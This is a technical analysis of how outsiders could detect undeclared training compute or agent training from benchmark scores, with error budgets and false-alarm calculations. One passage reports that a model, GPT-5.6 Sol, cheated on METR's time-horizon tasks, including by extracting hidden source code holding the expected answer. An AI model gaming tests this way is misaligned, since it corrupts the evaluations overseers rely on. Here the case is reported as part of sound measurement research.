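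Training can target even a single program. Yang and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 700 extra recordings from SymPy, a maths program and one of the 12 programs in SWE-bench. Its score on later SymPy bugs rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, with only a slight loss elsewhere. There were 22 such bugs, so the gain amounts to about two more fixes. Still, it suggests that a developer could concentrate training on whatever a regulator is known to test.

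These experiments don't show whether practice at fixing software also improves other kinds of agent work, such as using a browser or a desktop. Together AI lists web agents as future work. The nearest evidence is that Wei's model was trained only to write fixes but could also find the relevant files and write tests when the harness prompted it to, though these are still software tasks. An outsider who suspects training on browser tasks would need to test the model in a browser, since a normal SWE-bench score might not rule it out.

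### The starting level

The gap has to be measured from the score a model would reach without agent training, and that score has risen quickly. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 6% to 7%, while Qwen3-32B, which is the same size but one generation newer, started at 23%. The tests used different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. But an outsider who expected 7% from every model of this size would attribute about 16 points of Qwen3-32B's score to hidden agent training before Together AI had done any.

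The newer starting level may not be free of agent training either. If Alibaba included some practice with tools in Qwen3's post-training, 23% is the level for a model that already has a little agent training. The problem is worse for larger models. Zeng and colleagues list OpenHands scores of 31.4% for Qwen2.5-Max, 32.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 56.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without knowing how each company trained its model, nobody can tell which of these scores belong in the reference group.

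Other declared training can also raise the starting level. Wei and colleagues report 31.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after extensive further training on raw records of code changes. That training is closer to pre-training on specialised data than to agent training, and the model ran in a harness that did much of the planning. A developer could truthfully declare such data and no agent training, and still have a model that scores well above others of its size.

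Reasoning training seems to raise agent scores less than agent training does. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as V3, and R1 scored 34.0% in OpenHands, 1.6 points higher than V3. Wei and colleagues list scores of 49.2% for R1 and 42.0% for V3 in the more structured Agentless harness. This evidence comes from one pair of models, but a developer that declared only reasoning training would have trouble using it to explain an extra 20 points.

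Suppose a developer releases a 32-billion-parameter model of the Qwen3 generation and declares no agent training. Good code data could explain a score of 30% on SWE-bench Verified, but a score of 55% would be suspicious. It would be more than double Qwen3-32B's starting score and typical of models that have had agent training. *SWE-Master* lists trained versions of Qwen3-32B at 39.4% and 54.6%, and its own 32-billion-parameter model reached 61.4%.

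The same test leaves leading models too little room to show the effect of agent training. *SWE-Universe* reports 75.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking after agent training. A model that already scored that much without such training could gain at most 25 points, and probably fewer because of the faulty tests. An outsider would need harder tasks to see the effect.

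## Comparing agent skill with the model's other skills

An outsider can also predict a model's agent score from its scores on other tests, without using its compute at all. If two models know about as much and reason about equally well, but one is far better at agent tasks, its developer probably trained it for them. The prediction and the remainder can be written as

r = y − f(g)

- y is the model's measured agent score, such as the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs it fixes.
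- g is its general capability, measured on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning that don't involve tools or long tasks.
- f is a curve fitted to reference models. It gives the agent score we would expect from a model with general capability g.
- r is the remainder. A large positive r suggests agent training that the developer didn't declare.

### Why errors in declared compute mostly cancel

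This formula doesn't use compute. Suppose a developer declares 10^24 FLOP but used 3 × 10^24. Predictions based on the declared compute would be too low on nearly every test. But the extra compute also raises the model's knowledge and reasoning scores, which raises g and therefore the expected agent score f(g). The same is true of unusually efficient methods, as long as they improve all skills together. The large differences in efficiency between developers that make predictions from compute so unreliable therefore cause much less error here.

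This test can therefore detect only a change in the balance of a model's skills, not hidden pre-training compute. But it works on commercial models whose compute is secret.

There is some evidence that measured capability is a better starting point for prediction than training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of predicting benchmark scores for 38 models, each time fitting a curve to older models and testing it on newer ones. The root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 6.8 percentage points using a combined score from the other benchmarks, 10.2 using training compute and 14.6 using release date. These benchmarks did not test agent skill, so the comparison does not show whether the combined score also predicts agent skill better than compute does.

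The cancellation fails if the general tests are too easy. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports six models that all scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. When a model is near the top of a knowledge test, more compute can hardly raise g, but it may still raise y. The remainder then grows even if the developer did no agent training. An outsider should therefore measure g with tests on which the best models still have room to improve.

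### Observational scaling laws

The main study of this approach is by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They wanted to study scaling without training their own models, so they used public models from many companies. In slightly simplified notation, they assume that

g = θ × log C + ν

y = h × σ(β × g + α)

where C is training compute and σ is the standard S-shaped function. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. The constants h, β and α are the same for every family. Two models with the same g should therefore have the same agent score, whoever made them and however much compute they took. Agent training breaks this second equation, and r measures by how much.

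Ruan and colleagues measured g using the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a test of writing short functions). They used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third emphasises programming. In the experiments, g is a list of these three numbers. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

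Ruan and colleagues measured agent skill with AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. They set aside the top 10% of models on each (GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard). They fitted the curve to the weaker models, none better than GPT-3.5, and used it to predict the scores of those set aside. They report that the predictions were accurate, even though the weaker models scored more than 10% lower.

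This is encouraging, but it is only three predictions about two models. The models also date from a period when, according to the paper, nobody knew whether training on language and code would carry over to agent tasks, so they are a fairly good but very old reference group for models without agent training.

HumanEval had a large fitted weight on both agent benchmarks, so programming skill is one of the best predictors of agent skill. But training on software tasks can also raise programming scores, as it did in Wei and colleagues' experiment. If the outsider includes code tests in g, r will show only part of the effect it is meant to measure. If the outsider leaves them out, f predicts less accurately, and a developer that honestly declared a lot of code data may look suspicious.

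In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) criticises the method on other grounds, arguing that the first component is mostly a stand-in for model size and that principal component analysis overfits the benchmarks in the sample. His alternative separates size, capability and measurement error, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. This matters here because f has to work on an agent test that was not used to measure g.

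### A more recent test

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted agent scores for 14 much newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They wanted a cheap substitute for agent tests, which can cost thousands of dollars per model. For each agent benchmark, they chose 100 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, fitted a formula to 13 of the models and predicted the score of the fourteenth. They repeated this, leaving out each model once.

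| Agent benchmark | What it tests | Average error | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Finding answers with a browser and other tools | 5.8 points | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 2.1 points | 0.61 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs from reports with images | 2.2 points | 0.80 |
| SWT-bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 5.1 points | 0.78 |

The correlation on SWE-bench Verified is the lowest of the four, which suggests that the error of 2.1 points is small partly because the 14 models had similar scores. Guessing the average score for every model might not have been much less accurate. A small r may therefore be less meaningful than the size of the error implies.

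Oddly, of the 100 questions that best predicted success at fixing bugs from text, 63 came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models well, while nearly all the models can already do the simpler coding questions. That may be right, but with thousands of candidate questions and only 14 models, some will match the agent scores by luck. One standard method they tried for comparison fitted all 14 models' SWE-bench Verified scores almost perfectly, but missed by 2.8 points on models left out of the fit. An outsider should judge f only by its errors on such left-out models.

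The main limitation Song and colleagues name is that the error may grow for a model trained substantially differently from those in the fit. For someone looking for undeclared training, such an error is the signal. The result is also qualified by the 30-point spread that Qin and colleagues found among models with nearly equal MMLU scores. MMLU no longer separated those models, and their developers may have differed a lot in how much agent training they did. General scores can therefore predict agent scores closely among similarly trained models but badly across a mixed group.

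### Forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast agent benchmark scores about a year ahead, in effect using Elo ratings in place of g. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The researchers extended the trend in Elo ratings over time, then converted the expected rating into an agent benchmark score using the relationship between the two.

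They forecast that agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 with a simple harness, and 87% with the best harnesses developers could build. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

*SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a score of 75.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which lies between the two SWE-bench forecasts. This single result can't show which forecast was closer, because other companies may have had better models and the harness matches neither forecast exactly. Faulty tests may also have put the higher forecast out of reach. If OpenAI's audit is right about them, a model that passed every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score just under 84%.

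The gap between the two forecasts shows how much r depends on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. That difference is about as large as the effect of agent training, so an outsider has to run the suspect model and all the reference models in the same harness, as Song and colleagues did.

A forecast based on dates is also a poor standard for judging a single developer. If every developer begins agent training in the same year, all their scores will rise above the old trend. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them to models that improved mainly through pre-training, while reasoning training was becoming important with OpenAI's o1.

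### One general ability or several

Whether r can work depends on how much agent skill can vary independently of a model's other skills. If all of a model's skills always rose and fell together, r would be close to zero whatever the developer did.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's explanation swaps the last two figures, but that would contradict its finding that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) A correlation of about 0.7 leaves roughly half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other, so a separate agent skill could exist.

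These correlations may also overstate how well a model's other skills predict its agent skill. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks agree more when the models come from very different years, because a 2025 model outscores one from 2019 on almost any test. An outsider who fits f to models from many years will get a close fit, but much of it will come from progress over time. The fit would probably be looser among models released within a few months of each other.

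Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks directly at what remains once general ability has been removed. It applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is only on the borderline of statistical significance, but it is very relevant here. These are its largest weights:

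| Benchmark | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (office work) | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse (desktop computer use) | 0.37 |
| OSWorld (desktop computer use) | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a game) | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | −0.26 |
| VPCT (visual physics puzzles) | −0.28 |
| VideoMME (understanding video) | −0.35 |

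A model scores high on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the article calls the component "Claudiness". The five lowest-scoring models, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that this fits Anthropic's reputation for focusing on coding agents.

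So the remainder can reflect a developer's priorities, at least roughly. However, a small r doesn't mean that a model is a weak agent. GPT-5 ranks near the bottom, yet it had a time horizon of about three hours when OpenAI released it. It was also strong at everything else, and a developer that trains its model intensively for every skill will produce a small r. The component itself would make a poor test because a model can score high on it by being bad at video, and because Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from similar models.

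Other studies find a larger general component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The share depends heavily on which benchmarks a study includes, and Epoch AI's set is unusually varied. Even in the 19-model study, the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04, so a strong general factor doesn't guarantee that any two skills are correlated. A general factor also doesn't have to be a single underlying ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites earlier work on 591 models in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, so bigger models may simply be better at many unrelated things.

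Epoch AI describes two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines a model's performance on every task, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and their scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once.

If the deep explanation were right, agent training would raise g along with y, and r would reflect little of the gain. If the contingent explanation is right, r depends on agent training but also on every other choice a developer makes. For example, a company that neglected mathematics would produce a model with a low g and therefore a positive r, even if it had done nothing unusual to improve the model's agent skill.

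Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. The experiments on bug-fixing agents are stronger evidence here, because agent scores rose by tens of points after training that was far too small to make the models much more capable in general. An outsider can therefore expect agent training to affect r, and should check the individual scores behind g to see whether a weakness elsewhere explains the result.

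A September 2026 version of the Epoch index has four axes and estimates agent skill as a separate ability. The other three axes are abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark can draw on all four in different proportions. This version predicts left-out scores much better than a single index does, which supports treating agent skill separately.

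However, the data are thin, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark and an average of about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, different runs of the estimate produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at every ability, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs disagreed with the other six about the human scores on the agent axis and about 18 older or smaller models. The results for leading models hardly changed.

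A regulator would often spot-check smaller models, for which these estimates are least stable. When few tests exist, the assumption about new releases also supplies part of a model's agent score, and it would be unfair to accuse a developer based on such a score. The outsider should run the same agent tests on every model in the comparison instead of filling in missing results.

### An example with numbers

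The following figures are invented. An outsider has a group of reference models that had no agent training. For each model, g is its average score on several hard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and y is its score on a bug-fixing benchmark in a fixed harness. Over the range of interest, a straight line fits the group well:

f(g) = 0.6 × g − 14

The suspect model has a general score of 70, so its expected agent score is 0.6 × 70 − 14 = 28%. It actually scores 52%, so r is 24 points. If the reference models usually fall within about 5 points of the line, a gap this large is very unusual. Agent training produces gains of about this size.

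Now suppose the developer had also used three times its declared compute, raising g from 65 to 70. The extra compute would have raised the expected agent score by 3 points, from 25% to 28%, and the measured score by about 3 points, so r would be 24 points with or without it. Someone who predicted the agent score from the declared compute would have found a gap of 27 points and attributed all of it to agent training.

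Agent training can affect g too. If it adds T points to the agent score and d points to the general score, then

r = T − 0.6 × d

Suppose a quarter of g comes from a test of predicting a program's output. A gain of 13.6 points on that test, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment, raises g by 3.4 points and the expected agent score by about 2. If the remainder is then 24 points, the training added about 26. This error is small, so including some code tests in g may be worthwhile if they make f more accurate.

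### Finding models without agent training

The example depends on a group of recent models that had no agent training, which is hard to find. Qin and colleagues describe growing efforts to improve agent performance through post-training, and a trend towards including agent data in pre-training as well. The 14 models in the study by Song and colleagues include GPT-5.2 Codex and Qwen3 Coder, and probably few, if any, of the 14 were trained without agent tasks. A line fitted to such models already includes the effect of agent training, which the outsider is trying to detect.

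If all the reference models in the example had agent training worth 24 points, the line would be 24 points higher, the suspect's expected score would be 52%, and r would be zero. If only half had it, the line would run between the two groups and r would be 12 points. Most reference models would then be about 12 points above or below the line, so the suspect wouldn't stand out.

An outsider can still use a line fitted to agent-trained models, because it shows how well a typical agent-trained model does at each level of general capability. If a developer declares no agent training but its model falls on that line, the result is suspicious even though its remainder is zero. The outsider also needs to know where models without agent training fall, because the two groups might overlap.

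Such a reference group is easy to build from older models, but it would be a poor one because starting scores can rise a lot in a single generation. They did so between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-32B. Higher general capability may explain part of such a rise, and f would account for that part, but a comparison with older models can't show what caused the rest.

Relying on developers' declarations is also risky, because false ones would shift the line, as false compute figures shift a scaling curve. If a third of the models in the "no agent training" group secretly had agent training that added 24 points, the line would rise by 8 points and the suspect model's remainder would fall from 24 to 16.

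A regulator could instead make its own reference models. It would give recent open base models, which have had only pre-training, the same ordinary instruction training without agent tasks, and test them all in one harness. It could then give copies of the same models a known amount of agent training and fit a second line. The regulator would know for certain what post-training each group had, and both groups would have the same pre-training.

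The group may not need to be large. In a related task, predicting how prompting techniques affect mathematics scores, Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same results as all 47, and they recommend testing 10 to 20. The models should have general scores above and below the suspect's, so the outsider doesn't have to extend the line beyond the data. They should also come from about the same period.

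The base models' pre-training may still have included agent data. Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agent work into questions that a base model can answer, such as which step to take next in fixing a bug. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8% on the software questions, while SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size, averaged 24.3%. They attribute differences like this mainly to whether the pre-training data suited agent tasks, but they compared models from different companies, so better data in general could also explain the differences. Still, a developer could add records of agent work to its pre-training data and truthfully declare that its post-training contained no agent tasks. The developer should therefore declare whether any stage of training included such records, and the regulator should choose base models whose pre-training data are open to inspection.

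Fully documented base models tend to be smaller than the best commercial ones, so the reference line would be most reliable for small and medium-sized models. For a leading model, the outsider would have to extend the line well beyond the reference group or compare the model with others that have probably all had agent training. In the second case, r can show only that a developer did more or better agent training than its competitors, not whether a developer that claims to have done none is telling the truth.

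## How wide the error bars are, and what they allow one to detect

An unexplained gain is meaningful only if models whose developers declared their training honestly rarely show one as large. How often they do depends on the errors in four things: the declared compute, the allowance for better methods, the curve that converts compute into a score, and the test. The outsider has the most control over the test, but changing the test's settings alone can shift a score by more than agent training does.

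### One model, many scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

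| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Reasoning effort changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by 3 in the Provider Adapter, so an outsider can't correct for effort by adding a fixed number of points.

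Scores from different harnesses are easy to compare by mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the lower score came from the Standard harness, where Astra led by 55 points, not 92.

OpenAI had already looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger difference between harnesses.

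Using one harness for every model is therefore necessary, but it can favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards this reasoning may handicap them more than other companies' models. If the suspect model loses more than the reference models do, its score will be too low and the outsider may miss undeclared training. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses separately, and a regulator could test every model in a common harness and in its developer's preferred one.

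### How uncertain time horizons are

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The results appear below with those for two earlier models:

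| Model and scoring rule | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

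METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, another leading model of 2026, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR did not consider any of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly from the long-term trend in capabilities. This was a reasonable way to judge how dangerous the model was, but it would not work for checking a declaration. The scores came from the developer being checked, and a method that assumes the model follows the trend cannot detect a departure from it.

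The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of task families, tasks and attempts, and estimates the horizon again each time. The choice of tasks alone often puts the ends of the interval a factor of 2 above and below the estimate. For each model, METR fits the curve

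p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the standard S-shaped function.

This curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few of them, which flattened the fitted curve and so moved the point where it falls to 50% to longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

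Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. It falls to about 7 hours if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower it by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. METR estimates that 80% of its human testers' individual times are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length.

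These errors can distort comparisons because they don't affect all models equally. Noise in the task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it could make a leading model look unusually capable next to those older reference models.

The tasks missing from a test can matter even more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The test had few long tasks, and the first estimate was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assuming Astra would fail all of them reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes.

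The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its index of general capability, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points. At that rate, the interval would span about 19 points, nearly as much as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 should help with the strongest models, although they warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a twofold error in a horizon is equivalent to an error of about 3.6 months in a model's release date.

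### An error budget

To compare the four errors, we express each in orders of magnitude of effective compute. An error of 1 means the outsider is off by a factor of 10, 0.5 by a factor of about 3, and 0.3 by a factor of 2. Each error below is a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of honest models fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. The conversions are rough because the published ranges come from different models and benchmarks.

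**Declared compute.** The parameter and hardware methods normally agree within a factor of 2, which is 0.30 in this unit. If 95% of honest figures are that accurate, the standard deviation is 0.30 / 1.96, or about 0.15.

The guess in Epoch AI's article is that better methods bring a yearly gain of 2 to 50 times, with 80% confidence. That range spans 1.4 factors of ten. An 80% interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the error (one standard deviation) is about 0.55 factors of ten if the reference models are a year old, and about 0.14 if they are three months old.

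**The curve and the developer's recipe.** The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro is 1.61 orders of magnitude. This spread, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, again covers 2.56 standard deviations, so the error is about 0.63 orders of magnitude. The error on MATH Level 5 is 0.89.

On a 200-question test with a fixed harness, a model with a true score of 60% will typically score about 3.5 points too high or too low by chance. On the GPQA Diamond trend, where tenfold compute adds 12 points, this measurement error is equivalent to 0.29 orders of magnitude of compute.

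Independent errors combine by adding their squares and taking the square root:

| Source of error | References three months old | References a year old |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Better methods | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Curve and recipe | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Measurement | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **Total** | **0.72** | **0.90** |

Differences between recipes are the largest source of uncertainty. With recent reference models, knowing the compute exactly and having a perfect test would reduce the total uncertainty only from 0.72 to 0.65. With older reference models, the allowance for better methods adds nearly as much uncertainty as the differences between recipes.

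However, the errors are not fully independent. The spread that Mertens and colleagues found already includes some errors in the models' compute figures and test scores, so the table partly double-counts those and overstates the total error. But a developer with an unusually good recipe may also be improving its methods faster than the industry, and those two errors would point the same way and add up to more than the table shows.

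Anthropic's recent acceleration shows how the second problem could arise. METR estimates the new rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, and The Indian Express gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's methods had been making training three times as efficient each year, and their yearly contribution to capability then rose 1.9-fold, the yearly efficiency gain would become about eightfold (3^1.9). An outsider who still assumed threefold would be wrong by 0.43 orders of magnitude after a year, as if Anthropic had hidden almost two thirds of its compute.

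If a detailed declaration halved the error due to the recipe, to 0.32, the total error for recent reference models would be about 0.5. This is an optimistic, unmeasured estimate of the method's best performance.

### What the alarm would catch

The following illustrative calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a regulator wants to raise an alarm for only 5% of honest models.

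1. On a bell curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The alarm therefore sounds at 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 factors of ten, when a model performs as if it had about 6.6 times its declared compute.
2. Suppose hidden compute triples the total. This moves the model up by log₁₀ 3, or 0.48. Chance errors have to supply the remaining 0.35, which is 0.69 standard deviations, and they do so about 24% of the time.
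3. Suppose instead that the true total is ten times the declared one. The model moves up by 1, which is 0.18 above the alarm level. The alarm fails only if errors pull the model back by more than that, so it catches about 64% of these cases.
4. Now suppose that 1 developer in 50 hides a tenfold total and the rest are honest. Among 1,000 models, 20 have false declarations and the alarm catches about 13 of them. It also sounds for 49 of the 980 honest models. Only 13 of the 62 alarms are true, or about 1 in 5.

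The same steps with a narrower and a wider spread give these results:

| Standard deviation | Alarm sounds at | Catches a tripled total | Catches a tenfold total | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 times declared compute | 48% | 95% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 times | 24% | 64% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 14 times | 17% | 41% | 14% |

The last column again assumes that 1 developer in 50 used ten times the compute it declared. With a standard deviation of 0.7, which is close to what the published ranges support, the check misses most tenfold understatements. It would not flag the model in the first worked example, which performed as if it had ten times its declared compute. About 8% of honestly declared models would have a gap at least that large.

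More precise predictions only partly solve the problem of false alarms. Even with an error of 0.3, where the check catches nearly every tenfold total, most alarms are false because there are so many honest developers. The regulator could instead raise the alarm threshold. With an error of 0.5, limiting false alarms to 1% of honest models puts the threshold at about 15 times the declared compute. About 43% of alarms are then true, but the check catches only 37% of tenfold totals.

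The other way to raise the share of alarms that are true is to test models already under suspicion, for example because the developer's two compute figures disagree or an employee has reported something. If 1 developer in 5 in the tested group hides a total ten times the declared one, about three quarters of the alarms are true at the original 5% setting. Nobody knows the real proportion of developers who do this, so a regulator shouldn't attach a probability of guilt to an alarm. But if an alarm leads only to a request for chip records, making 62 requests to find 13 false declarations may be acceptable.

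The check is almost useless against small understatements near a legal threshold. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 has understated its compute by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude. With a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the check would flag its model about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for a model whose compute was declared accurately.

### The same calculation for agent skill

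Agent training can be easier to detect because its effect is large compared with the error. Suppose the scores of a group of reference models without agent training have a spread of 7 points around the line, close to the error that Pimpale and colleagues found on tests of other skills. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test flags a model that scores more than 11.5 points (1.645 × 7) above the prediction.

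Now return to the mixed group from the earlier example, in which half the reference models had agent training worth 24 points, and suppose the outsider doesn't know this. The line is 12 points higher, and the spread widens to about 14. An outsider who sets the alarm from that spread will place it 23 points above the raised line, or 35 points above the level of a model without agent training. The gains measured in three of the bug-fixing experiments would then have very different chances of detection:

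| Gain from agent training | Caught with a clean group | Caught with a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 points (Pan and colleagues) | 62% | under 1% |
| 19 points (Together AI) | 86% | 1% |
| 31.6 points (Zeng and colleagues) | over 99% | 32% |

These figures also assume that the gain doesn't raise the model's general score, which would lower the remainder slightly.

With a clean reference group, the regulator can use a much stricter alarm. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would still catch about 99% of models with the largest gain. If 1 developer in 50 hid training that produced such a gain, two thirds of the alarms would be true, compared with 29% at a 5% false alarm rate. Building a clean reference group therefore helps far more than refining the formula.

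Public scores for leading models show much smaller differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has a general score (ECI) of 166 and a software score of 164. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a general score of 164 and a software score of 167. Epoch AI puts its general and specialised scores on the same scale, so subtracting the general score from the software score leaves a remainder of −2 for Astra and +3 for Fable 5.1. A specialised score can rest on only two benchmarks, so a remainder of 3 points would be weak grounds for suspecting a developer.

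### What reduces the errors

Using several benchmarks reduces errors that differ from one test to the next, such as luck with particular questions. It does nothing about errors that affect every test in the same way. If s is the shared error, u is the separate error on each test and n is the number of tests, the error in their average is

√(s² + u²/n)

Suppose s, the error shared by all tests, is 0.4 and u, the error specific to each test, is 0.3, so a single test has an error of 0.5. Averaging four tests reduces the error to 0.43 and averaging nine reduces it to 0.41, but adding more tests can never bring it below 0.4. For example, too small an allowance for better methods would make every prediction too low, and the model would then look suspicious on every test. Several similar gaps for one model are therefore less convincing than they look.

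Releases from the same developer may also share an error, because a developer with an efficient recipe will probably use it again. Averaging the gaps across its models would not remove that shared error. Subtracting the old model's gap from the new one's would remove it, as long as the recipe had the same effect on both. With the same invented figures, only the models' separate errors remain, and the error in the change is 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. If the developer began hiding nine tenths of its compute between the two releases, this check would catch it about 76% of the time, compared with 64% for a test of one model. It would miss hidden training that raised both models equally.

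Adding more reference models also helps only up to a point. With 100 independent models, an outsider could locate the middle of the trend to within about 0.06, a tenth of the 0.63 spread. The next honestly declared model would still typically fall 0.63 above or below the trend, so an outsider could mistake the effect of an unusual recipe for hidden compute. Reducing that spread requires more information about the suspect model, especially its data and post-training.

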